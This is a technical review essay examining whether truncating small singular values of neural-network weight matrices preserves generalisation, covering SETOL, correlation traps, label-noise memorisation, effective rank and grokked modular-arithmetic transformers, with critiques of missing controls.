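SETOL (semi-empirical theory of learning) uses methods from statistical physics to estimate how much one layer contributes to accuracy on new data, given only the singular values of its weight matrix. It treats the trained matrix as a "teacher" and averages over random "student" matrices with a similar distribution of singular values. To make this average calculable, Martin and Hinrichs assume that everything in the layer that generalises lies in the space spanned by its leading components, which they call the effective correlation space. The truncation experiment tests this assumption, which implies that a network reduced to those components should have the same test error as the full network.

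The premise does not specify how many components count as leading. Martin and Hinrichs tried two rules for choosing the number, one taken from earlier work on heavy-tailed spectra and the other from the algebra of the theory.

### Heavy tails and the exponent α

Both rules use eigenvalues instead of singular values. For a weight matrix W with N rows and M columns, Martin and Hinrichs form the matrix X = WᵀW/N, whose eigenvalues are λ = σ²/N, where σ are the singular values of W. The components with the largest singular values therefore also have the largest eigenvalues.

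Martin and Michael Mahoney had earlier found that well-trained layers often have heavy-tailed spectra instead of the sharp upper edge that the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts. Above some starting value, the density of the eigenvalues is roughly proportional to the power law λ^(−α), so a smaller α means a heavier upper tail. Among the eigenvalues above the starting value, a fraction 10^(1−α) are more than ten times that value, which is 10% when α is 2, 1% when it is 3 and 0.1% when it is 4.

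To fit the law, their software tries many starting points for it, estimates α for each, and picks the one with the smallest difference between the fitted and actual cumulative distributions. Two quite different starting points can fit almost equally well, as Martin and Hinrichs show for a layer of a well-known image classifier.

They call the wider pattern heavy-tailed self-regularization because they believe that training itself restrains the weights much as an explicit penalty would. They treat α as a measure of a layer's quality. A layer with α above 6 is close to random, one between 2 and 6 is well trained, and one below 2 is overfitted. They report that 80% to 90% of the layers in large, well-trained networks have an α between 2 and 6, and regard 2 as ideal.

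The variance of a power law becomes infinite when its exponent falls to 3, and the mean when it falls to 2. Part of their case for 2 is the mistaken claim that the variance becomes infinite only below that value. The mean eigenvalue is proportional to the spectral energy, so below 2 a handful of components would hold much of the energy however large the matrix was. That is a reason to expect such layers to behave differently, but it doesn't make 2 a sharp boundary for accuracy. When Martin and Hinrichs trained only the first hidden layer of their classifier, α fell well below 2 and test error could still keep falling, though more slowly.

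### Two rules for the cut

The power-law rule keeps every component whose eigenvalue lies above the start of the fitted power law. The product rule keeps the components with the largest eigenvalues whose product is 1. For example, if the eigenvalues are 4, 2, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, multiplying them in order gives 4, 8, 4, 1 and 0.1. The product reaches 1 at the fourth eigenvalue, so the rule keeps the first four components and drops the fifth.

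Martin and Hinrichs call the product rule the exact renormalization group condition, after a technique in physics. It comes from a change of variables in their derivation, which multiplies the average over student matrices by a power of this product. When the product is 1, the extra factor disappears and the formula becomes much simpler. That step doesn't involve new images, so only an experiment can show whether the cut separates what generalises from the rest.

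The rule also depends on the scale of the eigenvalues. Doubling all five in the example gives running products of 8, 32, 32, 16 and 3.2, which never come down to 1, so the scale has to be fixed first. Dividing by N is not enough. The initial weights between the two hidden layers have a variance of about 0.005, which is also the average eigenvalue of X, so every product would be far below 1. For the product rule, Martin and Hinrichs also normalise the matrix "to M", the number of columns. They do not explain this, but the natural reading is that the eigenvalues should add up to M, so that their average is 1. On that reading, the five eigenvalues in the example shrink by about a quarter, the running products become 2.9, 4.3, 1.6 and 0.3, and the best cut comes after three components instead of four.

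The advantage of fixing the average is that rescaling two adjacent layers in opposite directions, which leaves a ReLU network's function unchanged, no longer changes the cut. But fixing the average also guarantees that every matrix has a cut, even one of pure noise, because positive numbers with an average of 1 cannot have a product above 1. For an untrained 300-by-100 matrix, the Marchenko–Pastur law implies that the product rule keeps about 85 of the 100 components and 96% of the spectral energy, so the rule truncates very little early in training.

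### The experiment

The classifier had hidden layers of 300 and 100 units and an output layer with one unit for each digit. Martin and Hinrichs trained it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was either the default of 0.01 or 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 times that value. For each of the six rates, they trained five networks from different random seeds, stopping when the training loss had not fallen by more than 0.0001 over three epochs (passes through the training images).

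At each epoch they replaced the weight matrices of both hidden layers with truncated versions, left the output layer whole, and measured the error on the training and test images. Unlike Berlyand and colleagues, who mostly truncated as part of training, they truncated only for these measurements, so the network could not adapt to the truncation.

Before truncation, the networks improved as the learning rate rose to 16 times the default, and α in the first hidden layer fell towards 2. At 32 times the default, α dropped below 2, and both training and test error rose sharply and varied much more between seeds. Changing the number of images per training step instead of the learning rate gave nearly the same results.

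### What truncation changed

Under the product rule, truncation left test error almost unchanged at every epoch. But in the earliest epochs, the truncated networks made fewer training errors than the full ones. Martin and Hinrichs suggest that useful structure had begun to form in the large eigenvalues while the random initial weights still swamped it, so truncation removed some of the noise. Later in training, at learning rates up to 16 times the default, truncation eventually raised training error by about 0.002, or some 120 of the 60,000 images.

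The power-law rule cut more and did more damage. It raised both errors, and after the first few epochs it raised training error more than test error. The damage shrank as training went on, and it was smallest at the best learning rate, 16 times the default, where training error rose by about 0.0025, or 150 images. At 32 times the default the pattern broke down under both rules. The damage varied more between seeds, and under the power-law rule the gap between training and test damage widened again. (The paper's formula for these changes gives a loss of accuracy a negative sign, but its plots and discussion treat positive values as damage.)

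Generalisation also depended on components outside the heavy upper tail. Test error rose without the components that the product rule kept and the power-law rule dropped, so they must have helped with new images. Martin and Hinrichs accept this, and say that the power-law rule underestimates the effective correlation space while the product rule overestimates it. They expect the two cuts to meet when α reaches 2, and in the first hidden layer the cuts moved closer together as the learning rate rose. The same trend appears in pretrained image and language models, although for those they only compared the positions of the cuts, without truncating the models.

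This convergence complicates their reading of the learning-rate results. They take the smaller damage at better learning rates as a sign that generalisation had become more concentrated in the tail. But as α falls towards 2, the power-law cut moves down towards the product-rule cut and removes less. Removing less would normally do less damage, wherever the network stored what it had learned. Comparing truncations at equal numbers of components, or at equal shares of spectral energy, could distinguish between the two explanations.

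The flat test error under the product rule is sounder evidence, at least late in training, because it shows that the components the rule kept were sufficient for test accuracy. But Martin and Hinrichs conclude that only the effective correlation space contributes to generalisation. Supporting that would require a second run with the discarded components alone, since these might duplicate part of what the kept components encode.

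### Were the lost answers spurious?

However long training lasted, truncation made the network misclassify some training images that the full network had classified correctly, so those answers depended on the discarded components. Martin and Hinrichs argue that because training had not eroded these components, they were most likely contributing "spuriously correct answers". But training preserves anything that lowers the training loss, whether it is part of a general rule or an accident of one image, so the components' persistence shows only that they were useful on the training set.

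That leaves the gap between training and test error, which could arise without any memorisation. Let e be the error before truncation, a the share of right answers that become wrong, and b the share of wrong answers that become right. Then

change in error = a(1 − e) − be.

On the training images e is close to zero, so the second term is too, and nearly every changed answer is a new mistake. On the test images the network already makes mistakes, and correcting some of them can offset the new ones. Misclassified images often have small margins, so even a slight change to the weights may correct a fair share of them.

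Suppose that a network classifies every training image correctly and has a test error of 2%. Suppose also that, on both sets, truncation makes 0.2% of the right answers wrong and corrects 10% of the wrong ones. MNIST has 10,000 test images, so the outcome would be as follows.

| | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Right before truncation | 60,000 | 9,800 |
| Wrong before truncation | 0 | 200 |
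| Right answers spoiled | 120 | about 20 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 0 | 20 |
| Net change in errors | 120 more | about none |

With these invented rates, training error rises by 0.002 and test error does not change, which matches the reported pattern. In this example, the discarded components contain nothing specific to the training images.

The results from the early epochs fit this explanation. While the networks still made many training errors, truncation under the product rule could reduce them, and the damage to training answers appeared only later. However, a gradual build-up of memorised answers would look much the same. The results at the highest learning rate fit less well. Training error stayed well above zero, which should have left more room for corrections, yet the gap under the power-law rule widened. These results varied so much between seeds that they are weak evidence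 for either explanation.

Counting the two kinds of changed answer separately would be a better test. If truncation made correct answers wrong at the same rate in both sets, the gap would come from the ceiling on training accuracy. If it did so more often for the training images, the discarded components would appear to help classify those images in particular. Measuring loss or margins would also avoid the ceiling, and training with label noise would show in advance which answers the network had to memorise.

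### The missing control

Martin and Hinrichs report no comparison between truncation and a random change of equal size. The closest they come to a control is a set of runs with other cut rules that ignored the shape of the spectrum. They mention these runs only in a footnote, calling the outcomes "trivial or uninteresting" and giving no numbers, so a reader cannot tell whether the other rules destroyed the network, left it intact or produced the same gap.

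A fairer control than deleting an equal number of random directions would be to keep all the components and add a random matrix with the same spectral energy as the discarded part. The trailing components have the smallest singular values, so deleting random directions would usually remove more of the matrix. If adding the random matrix also raised training error by 0.002 and left test error unchanged, the gap would not be evidence of where the network stores memorised answers. If it raised training error much less, the case for something specific in the trailing components would be considerably stronger. The check would be easy to run because the network is small and Martin and Hinrichs have published their code.

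The small size of the effect is a further reason for caution, because the argument about spurious answers rests entirely on the 0.2% of training answers that truncation did not preserve. It preserved the other 99.8%, so the paper's conclusion that the leading components reproduce the *training* accuracy is nearly true.

### Large components that do harm

At 32 times the default learning rate, Martin and Hinrichs found a different kind of problem, which they call a correlation trap. To look for one, they randomly shuffle all the entries of a weight matrix and compute the eigenvalues of the shuffled matrix. Shuffling keeps the weights but destroys their arrangement, so the eigenvalues should follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. A trap is an eigenvalue that still lies clearly above the law's upper edge. The first hidden layer had one at 32 times the default rate but none at 16 times.

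Since the arrangement is gone, a trap must come from the weights' values. Either a few weights are very large or the average weight is too far from zero. The detection threshold of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi implies that a 300-by-100 matrix of otherwise random weights produces an outlier once the average exceeds only about 8% of the standard deviation. Martin and Hinrichs acknowledge that such a shift can be harmless and do not claim that every trap lowers accuracy.

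Martin's later work with Hari Prakash, *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026), concentrates on these traps. It studies grokking, in which a network fits its training examples quickly but starts to do well on new ones only much later. They trained a three-layer network with 200 units in each hidden layer on a subset of MNIST for ten million steps, far beyond the usual stopping point. Test accuracy rose late, peaked at around one million steps and then collapsed, while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this collapse "anti-grokking". The plotted test accuracy for the digit network fell only to about 0.5, well above the 0.1 expected by chance for ten digits, although their abstract describes the collapse as a return to chance.

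| Without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) | Before generalising (100,000 steps) | Peak test accuracy (1 million) | After collapse (10 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α, first hidden layer | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| α, second hidden layer | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Traps, first hidden layer | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Traps, second hidden layer | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These averages support a link between traps and the collapse. With weight decay, the first hidden layer had only two traps at the end and test accuracy fell less. The averages support α = 2 as the ideal less strongly, since α averaged 2.9 across the two layers at peak accuracy. An earlier workshop version, *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025), lists one trap per layer at the peak, although its text places the first traps during the collapse. This discrepancy affects whether traps could serve as an early warning.

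Prakash and Martin also displayed the input direction of the first layer's leading component as an image. Before the network generalised, the image looked like noise. At peak accuracy it was a smooth ring, and after the collapse it contained shapes resembling an 8. Prakash and Martin interpret these shapes as memorised prototypes from the training data. The image alone doesn't prove this, but it is at odds with any general rule that overfitting is found in the trailing components. If the leading component of an overtrained network holds memorised material, truncation will preserve that material.

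Testing whether a suspect structure is harmful requires removing it. In *Detecting Overfitting in Neural Networks During Long-Horizon Grokking Using Random Matrix Theory*, Prakash and Martin (2026) compared suppressing traps with an edit to the largest individual weights, matched in number and in total squared change. The truncation experiment lacked this kind of control. Suppressing the traps improved generalisation more than editing the largest weights did. This result is not directly comparable with truncation, because a trap belongs to the shuffled matrix and need not correspond to any single component of the original one.

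Some traps had no visible effect, and others supported useful predictions. To rank them without real data, Prakash and Martin fed the network random inputs and measured how much its output distribution changed when they suppressed each trap. The ranking agreed with the one from real inputs. It measures how strongly a trap influences the network, but they still needed labelled test images to find out whether removing the trap would help or hurt.

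## Image classifiers trained with wrong labels

The digit classifier was trained on correct labels, so its right answers could have come from either a learned rule or memory. Label noise removes this ambiguity, because a network can reproduce shuffled labels only by memorizing them.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, introduced this test for modern networks by training standard image classifiers once on true labels and once on random ones, with the same architecture and training settings. On CIFAR-10, a fully connected network with three layers of 512 units reached 100% training accuracy both times. Its test accuracy was 52.4% with true labels and 10.5% with random ones, roughly the same as guessing among ten classes. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.2% of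 the random labels.

Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers with wrong labels to show that a network's size cannot explain why it generalises. The test is also useful for locating learned correlations, because it yields pairs of networks that differ only in their training labels and in random variation.

A network trained on partly shuffled labels learns a rule and memorises exceptions to it. Suppose an experimenter shuffles 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10. About a tenth of those stay correct by chance, so 36% of the images end up with a wrong label. A network that applied the true rule perfectly would match only 64% of the training labels, so a network that matches all of them must have memorised the other 36%.

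### Deleting components from networks with label noise

Staats and colleagues combined this test with spectral ablation. They used a fully connected network with hidden layers of 1,024, 512 and 512 units, and miniAlexNet, a small network with two convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. They trained both on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images for 100 epochs, with different shares of the labels shuffled, and every network reached 100% training accuracy. Then they set singular values to zero, starting with the smallest, and tracked accuracy without retraining.

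The difference between correct and shuffled labels was largest in miniAlexNet's second convolutional layer. The network trained on correct labels kept its training accuracy until about 90% of the layer's singular values had been removed, while accuracy dropped sharply after about 30% for the network trained on fully shuffled labels. Reshaped into a matrix, the layer has 300 singular values, so the first network needed roughly 30 of them to maintain its accuracy and the second roughly 210. Training accuracy also fell earlier with noisy labels in the fully connected network.

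To study test accuracy, Staats and colleagues used networks trained on correct labels, including AlexNet and VGG19, two larger classifiers that others had trained on ImageNet. Only the largest singular values mattered for test accuracy in the layers they truncated. They conclude that the largest singular values encode the rule, intermediate ones encode the memorised labels, and the smallest contribute nothing.

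There is good evidence that the larger singular values are sufficient for the rule, but those experiments did not test the effect of removing them. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, ran both tests on four networks, trained for image classification, image generation, speech recognition and language modelling. At each stage of training, Yunis removed either the larger or the smaller half of the singular values from every matrix except the last. With only the larger half, the networks performed nearly as well as the full ones, and that half lowered the loss much more than the smaller half did. However, these networks had learned from correct data, so the result is little evidence of where networks store wrong labels.

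The claim about memorised labels is less well supported, because removing any part of a network may do more damage if the network has memorised a lot. Collins, Bigdeli and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks*, found signs of this when they compressed the outputs of layers instead of the weights. Their convolutional networks lost accuracy sooner if they had learned more random labels, even when the researchers silenced channels at random. Some of the early drop that Staats and colleagues saw might therefore have appeared whichever components they deleted. They don't report a matched random deletion, which would have shown how much.

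Collins and colleagues also found that the difference between networks was concentrated in the deeper convolutional layers when some labels were random, but shifted to earlier layers when all of them were. The comparison of 30% with 90% includes a network that had no rule to learn, so it may be a poor guide to how one matrix stores both a rule and its exceptions.

Even the network trained with correct labels had probably memorised some of its answers. miniAlexNet classified 100% of its training images correctly but only 78.5% of its test images, and its training accuracy held when 90% of the components in that layer were removed. If memorised images account for much of the 21.5-point gap, the 10% of components with the largest singular values, together with the other layers, were enough to produce those answers too. The boundary between large and intermediate singular values may therefore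 separate answers that are easy to store from those that are hard to store, rather than general rules from memorised answers.

The singular vectors do little to distinguish these readings. In the fully connected network's first layer, shuffling 40% of the labels barely changed the randomness test's results for vectors with large singular values, and shuffling all the labels made those vectors look only somewhat more random. Nonrandom leading vectors therefore appear even when the labels follow no rule, so their presence does not prove that the network learned one. They may reflect regularities in the images.

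### A filter for memorised labels

If wrong labels depend on the lower components more than the rule does, deleting those components should improve answers on new images. This is a better test than the drop in training accuracy, because fragility alone does not predict an improvement. Staats and colleagues found one. With 40% of the labels shuffled, removing about 90% of the singular values raised the fully connected network's test accuracy by up to 2.5 percentage points. (Their main text describes deletions in all hidden layers, while the figure caption mentions only the second.)

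They then turned the deletion into a filtering algorithm:

1. Fit the Marchenko–Pastur law to a layer's bulk, which gives the noise level and the upper edge of the bulk.
2. Shrink the singular values above that edge with the shift formula, to undo the inflation caused by noise. Each component keeps its old place in the ranking, even if its new value is smaller than some values in the bulk.
3. Delete components in the order of that ranking, from the bottom up. Keep the version with the highest accuracy on 2,000 validation images.
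4. Compare this version with the best one obtained by deletion alone, and keep the better of the two.
5. Begin with the last hidden layer and work back to the first, leaving each filtered layer in place while treating the next. Do not filter the output layer, which has only ten singular values.

Keeping the old ranking matters because the formula shrinks values just above the edge the most. If the values were re-ranked after shrinking, step 3 might delete an outlier before much of the bulk. Staats and colleagues shrank values only in the fully connected network's first two layers, but deleted components in all the hidden layers.

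The cut was chosen using validation images and the final scores came from 8,000 other images, so the gains show that some cut helps. They do not confirm that the theoretical edge of the bulk separates useful components from harmful ones, because random matrix theory determined only the shrinking. Over ten random seeds, the average gain was roughly 1 point with 20% of the labels shuffled and several points with more noise. The largest reported improvement is 6 points.

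These gains recover only part of the accuracy lost to label noise. The table gives the fully connected network's test accuracy before filtering, for the regular training schedule and for a much longer one.

| Labels shuffled | Test accuracy, 100 epochs | Test accuracy, 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57.0% | 56.0% |
| 20% | 48.3% | 47.8% |
| 40% | 40.6% | 38.8% |
| 80% | 23.1% | 19.1% |

At 40% label noise, accuracy fell by more than 16 points, and deletion alone recovered at most 2.5 of them. Some of the remaining loss was probably unrecoverable because the network had fewer correct labels to learn from. The wrong labels may have caused the rest by distorting the leading components too.

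After the longer schedule, filtering did not improve test accuracy at any noise level, and accuracy began to fall after fewer deletions. Staats and colleagues think that continued training had mixed information and noise until no clear boundary remained. If so, where memorised labels are stored in a network depends on when training stops, even though training accuracy was 100% under both schedules. The longer schedule also started at a fifth of the shorter one's learning rate, so the extra epochs may not be the only cause.

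The filter also failed on vgg19. Shrinking the singular values of its last layers could lower test accuracy. Filtering the first two layers raised validation accuracy by 0.3%, or about six of the 2,000 images, but the gain disappeared on the test set. ImageNet's labels contain some errors, but nobody had deliberately added wrong ones for the filter to remove.

### Why deletion might help

*Hessian Eigenvectors and Principal Component Analysis of Neural Network Weight Matrices* (2023) suggests that filtering works because training hardly changes the singular values in the bulk, so they hold only noise. This is compatible with the ablations, in which training accuracy under label noise depended on intermediate components, because a network can depend on a component that training never changed. For example, Farné and colleagues' model memorised exceptions with fixed random features because its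 readout had learned to use them. Similarly, an early layer's initial randomness might help later layers tell images apart.

Deleting such a component would erase memorised labels even though training had not stored them there. Staats and colleagues truncated only the trained matrices. Truncating the weight change instead would help distinguish the two cases, since it leaves the initial weights intact.

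In *Why Can Accurate Models Be Learned from Inaccurate Annotations?*, Si, Cui and colleagues (2025) examined the final classification layer. They used CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and allowed each image to have several labels. They flipped each possible label with probability p, adding it if it was absent and removing it if it was present. At p = 0.1, an image typically had about ten wrong labels, usually alongside the right one. Up to that level, the layer's leading singular vectors spanned nearly the same space as those of a network trained on clean labels, and accuracy was nearly as high. With more noise, the leading space changed as well.

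They support this with a bound for a linear classifier on fixed features. Wrong labels add a perturbation ΔW to the weights, and the angle θ between the old and new leading spaces satisfies

sin θ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ / δ,

where ‖ΔW‖ is the largest singular value of the perturbation and δ is the gap that separates the leading singular values from the rest. Their limit on ΔW grows with the square root of p. The bound is informative only when the right-hand side is below 1, and they do not calculate it for the trained networks.

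Si and colleagues also truncated the final weights of a classifier on six datasets whose items had several candidate labels. Mean accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.0%, mostly because of gains of 3.6 and 5.1 points on two datasets. When they restored the trailing components and refitted their singular values to the same inaccurate training labels, the mean rose to 52.2%. Truncation had therefore removed something helpful along with something harmful, because the trailing directions were of some use for new examples once their singular values were refitted.

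### Counting outliers

Other results come from inspecting singular values without deleting any. In *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*, Loftus (2026) trained a fully connected digit classifier on real MNIST labels and on fully shuffled ones. Both versions exceeded 99% training accuracy, but test accuracy was 98.3% with real labels and 9.9% with shuffled ones. Of the input layer's 512 singular values, 33 (6.4%) were outliers with real labels, compared with 389 (76%) with shuffled labels. Loftus gives the usual explanation that fitting unrelated labels takes many more directions than fitting a rule.

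This agrees in direction with the ablations, in which random labels made more components necessary. But an outlier need not be a necessary component. Loftus took the upper edge of the bulk from the untrained matrix, so a singular value can become an outlier merely because training enlarged the weights. Multiplying every weight of the untrained input layer by ten would make all 512 singular values outliers, though the network would have learned nothing. Larger weights cannot fully explain the result, because the shape of the spectrum also changed. Even with the best-fitting Marchenko–Pastur curve, the error was more than three times as large for the shuffled-label spectrum as for the real-label one.

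In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the deepest convolutional layer had 49% outliers when the labels were correct and 84% when they were shuffled. Staats and colleagues could delete about 90% of the components in a comparable layer of another network, trained with correct labels, before its training accuracy fell. The percentages are not strictly comparable because the networks differ, but they suggest that many outliers may be dispensable.

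The spectrum of a weight matrix can still reveal that a dataset contains wrong labels. Across 21 levels of label noise in the digit classifier, the power-law exponent α of the second layer predicted 98.4% of the variation in test accuracy. When Loftus kept the labels clean and varied the network's size and training settings instead, α predicted only 16.7%. Because α describes the whole matrix, it cannot show which components hold the wrong labels.

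### Does memorising raise or lower effective rank?

Effective rank measures how evenly a matrix's size is spread over its components. The calculation turns the singular values into shares p that add up to 1 and computes their entropy, H = −Σ p ln p. The effective rank is exp(H), which equals k for a matrix whose k nonzero singular values are all equal.

In Loftus's digit classifier, shuffled labels lowered the effective rank of the input layer. Yunis trained a four-layer fully connected network on CIFAR-10 with true and random labels, and found much higher effective rank in the middle layers with random labels. A convolutional network and a speech recogniser showed the same pattern less strongly, although the speech recogniser was too small to memorise all its random labels. Si and colleagues believe that noisy labels reduce effective rank, partly because they saw the spectrum flatten. But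 under the entropy definition, flattening on its own raises effective rank, and they report no calculated values for it.

Some of the confusion comes from differing definitions. Loftus computes the shares from squared singular values and divides exp(H) by the number of singular values. Yunis uses unsquared singular values and divides H by the rank. A matrix with 512 equal singular values scores 1 on Loftus's scale and about 0.012 on Yunis's.

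Squaring the singular values can even change which of two matrices has the higher exp(H). Suppose one matrix has a singular value of 10 and 99 of size 1, while another has 50 of size 1 and 50 close to zero. Without squaring, exp(H) is about 88 for the first matrix and 50 for the second. Squaring lowers the first to about 20, because the single large value then makes up about half of the total, and leaves the second at 50.

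However, that probably does not explain the disagreement. Loftus describes the real-label spectrum as a few large values above an intact bulk, and squaring lowers the effective rank of a spectrum with that shape. Even so, the real-label spectrum had the higher effective rank in the input layer. Dropping the squares would be more likely to widen that difference than to reverse it.

The choice of layer is a better candidate, because the order also reverses within Loftus's own results, under a single definition.

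| Network and layer | Real labels | Shuffled or random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Loftus, digit classifier, input layer | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Loftus, CIFAR-10 convolutional network, first fully connected layer | 0.691 | 0.933 |
| Yunis, CIFAR-10 fully connected network, middle layers | lower | higher |

Yunis draws conclusions only about the middle layers, so the two works do not contradict each other about any layer. The input layer may differ because it receives raw images. Neighbouring pixels in a digit image vary together and many border pixels hardly vary at all, so the weights can grow in some directions and stay near their starting values in others. A network that has to memorise every image might exaggerate this unevenness, which would lower the effective rank. Neither Loftus nor Yunis tests this explanation. Their fully connected networks also learned from different image sets.

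The two studies also differ in when training stopped. Loftus trained the digit classifier for 30 epochs and checked that most of the spectral differences persisted when the two versions had the same training loss. Yunis used a constant learning rate and trained for 300 epochs with each label type, so the network with true labels kept training long after it had fitted them.

In *Fisher Rank Inflation*, Bathula and Joshi (2026) show how much timing can matter when measuring a related quantity, the effective rank of the last layer's gradients. These gradients describe how each training example would change the weights. When half of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, the rank rose while the network was memorising the wrong labels and fell once it had fitted them. In one typical run, it peaked at epoch 40. At the peak, about 95 of the 100 examples that contributed most to the rank had wrong labels.

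A weight matrix, however, accumulates the effects of earlier gradient steps, so its effective rank need not fall when that of the gradients does. It is still unknown whether the input layer of the digit classifier would have ended up with a higher effective rank under shuffled labels if training had continued, or whether input layers generally behave differently from later ones. Measuring effective rank under both definitions in every layer, on both image sets, would distinguish these possibilities. Finding out which components the memorised labels need would still require deleting components and scoring the correctly labelled and mislabelled training images separately. If the network then gave the mislabelled images their true classes, the deletion would have removed the memorised labels but kept the general rule.

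## Small networks that lose their solution when truncated

Truncation can filter out memorised labels only if the network depends little on the random-looking part of its weights. Some small networks stop working without that part, even when training added almost nothing to it. In others, trained on arithmetic, truncation destroys a rule the network had learned almost perfectly, and the reason is less clear.

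### Weights that barely leave their random start

In "lazy" training, the weights end up very close to their random starting values. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) induced lazy training in a small image classifier by multiplying the scores entering the final softmax by 15, so that tiny changes in the weights had a large effect on the class probabilities. They also divided the loss by 15², which let them keep a normal learning rate.

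An ordinary network with three hidden layers of 512 units, trained on CIFAR-10, reached 53% test accuracy, while a lazy network of the same size reached 44%. Removing the smallest 20% of the singular values from all three hidden layers had a negligible effect on the ordinary network but significantly reduced the lazy network's accuracy.

This deletion is small by the usual measure, spectral energy. The smallest fifth of the singular values hold only about 0.7% of the energy in a random 512-by-512 matrix and about 10% in the wider first layer. The lazy network's matrices are almost random, so a test based on the Marchenko–Pastur law would classify nearly all of their components as noise.

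The lazy network probably loses its solution because its answers depend on small adjustments to a large random signal, and deleting components can disturb that signal by as much as the adjustments themselves. In the ordinary network, training has enlarged the components that matter, so the same disturbance is small by comparison. Staats and colleagues did not compare the deletion with a random change of equal size, so the lazy network may be sensitive to any change of that size rather than especially dependent on its smallest singular values.

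A second test shows that a network can depend on weights that store nothing it has learned. Staats and colleagues trained two networks with hidden layers of 512, 512, 256 and 256 units, but froze the first two layers of one network at their random initial values. The partly frozen network reached 46% test accuracy and the fully trained one 53.5%. They then deleted singular values from those two layers in both networks until the sum of the singular values (not of their squares) had fallen by 80%. Accuracy fell to 50% in the fully trained network and to chance in the partly frozen one.

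If the smallest singular values were deleted first, about 49 of the 512 components would have survived in the frozen square layer. The trained layer probably kept fewer, because its large singular values account for more of the sum.

The frozen random layers cannot have stored any learned correlation, because training never changed them. Yet by the usual standard of ablation, at least some of their deleted components were necessary. The later layers had learned to use the mixtures of pixels that the frozen layers produced, and the deletion changed those mixtures. Retraining the later layers on the truncated signal might have recovered much of the accuracy, which would mean that the deleted components were needed only because the later layers had adapted to them.

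### Arithmetic modulo 97

Modular arithmetic gives a network an exact rule to learn. Addition modulo 97 takes the remainder after dividing the sum of two numbers by 97, so 60 + 50 gives 13. There are only 9,409 possible input pairs, and an experimenter can withhold half of them for testing.

In *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, Yongzhong Xu trained transformers on three such tasks at once: x + y, xy and x² + y². The tasks shared the attention and feed-forward layers (the trunk), but each had its own output layer. Xu used three model sizes, from 315,427 to 2.2 million parameters, and five strengths of weight decay, from 0.1 to 1.0. All 15 networks grokked, generalising to the withheld pairs long after fitting the training pairs, and ended with at least 97% test accuracy on average.

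Xu then simplified the weight change, which is the trained weights minus their initial values, in three ways:

- **Matrix by matrix.** Truncate the weight change of every trunk matrix to the same rank, and add each result to the initial matrix.
- **Jointly.** Write each trunk matrix's weight change as one long row, stack the 12 or 24 rows, and truncate the stack.
- **Along the training trajectory.** Write each saved checkpoint as a single vector containing every weight in the model, subtract the initial weights, and apply the SVD to the stack of checkpoints. Keep only the part of the final weight change that lies along the leading few directions.

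The embeddings and output layers kept their trained values in the comparison below, which gives mean test accuracy over the three tasks.

| Model | Rank 64 per matrix, weight decay 0.1 | Rank 64, weight decay 0.3 | Rank 64, weight decay 1.0 | Five trajectory directions, all weight decays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (2 layers, width 128) | 67% | 22% | 3.5% | 93–98% |
| Medium (4 layers, width 128) | 87% | 38% | 3.3% | 94–99% |
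| Large (4 layers, width 256) | 74% | 70% | 8.2% | 97–99% |

Xu's introduction describes the rank-64 results as chance level (about 1%), but only the worst were close to that. Joint truncation to half rank usually did worse, at 1% to 11%. This is weak evidence about where the correlations reside, because there is no obvious reason for the weight changes of different matrices to resemble one another, so halving the rank of the stack discards much of what distinguishes them.

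Xu concludes that grokked solutions are "holographic", meaning that the learned algorithm is spread across nearly all the singular components of all the matrices. How these components work together can be seen only in the training trajectory, in this account. If so, the rule could not be found in the leading components of any one matrix. But Xu truncated only weight changes, never the trained matrices, and this may account for much of the damage from truncation.

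### What a truncated weight change leaves behind

Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step, so it gradually erases the initial random values. The weight change must record this erasure. If L is what the network learned and c is the fraction of the initial matrix that survives, then

trained matrix = L + c × (initial matrix),

weight change = L − (1 − c) × (initial matrix).

During training, weight decay erases random values that were in the initial matrix, and adding the full weight change to that matrix cancels them. If the change is truncated, some of these values remain, so the reconstructed network contains noise that the trained network did not.

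Truncating a trained matrix can give a different result from truncating its weight change, as a two-by-two example shows. Suppose the initial matrix has rows (0, 0) and (0, 1), weight decay erases the 1, and learning adds a 5 in the top left corner. The trained matrix has rows (5, 0) and (0, 0), so truncating it to rank one changes nothing. The weight change has rows (5, 0) and (0, −1). Truncating it to rank one drops the −1, so adding the result to the initial matrix gives rows (5, 0) and (0, 1), which keeps the learned 5 but restores the noise that weight decay had erased.

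This could explain why rank-64 accuracy fell as weight decay rose, but not because weak decay left more of the initial matrix in place, with less to cancel. The networks with weak decay trained for much longer, so they lost nearly all of their initial weights too. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step multiplies the initial weights by 0.9999. The small model needed about 157,000 steps to grok at that setting, enough to shrink its initial weights to less than a millionth of their size. With a weight decay of 1.0, it needed about 25,000 steps, which also erased them almost completely.

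Truncation should therefore have restored about the same amount of noise in both cases. Strong decay probably kept the learned weights smaller, so the same noise did more harm. This is an inference, since Xu does not report the sizes of the learned and random parts separately.

The singular values of the weight changes fit this account. In the small and medium models, reaching 90% of the spectral energy took about 51% of the possible rank on average, and reaching 99% took about 80%. For a large square matrix of pure noise, the figures are 51% and 77%. Most of the energy in the weight change may therefore belong to the erased initial values. If so, the 88% of the energy kept at rank 50, where accuracy fell to chance, is a poor measure of how much of the learned part survived.

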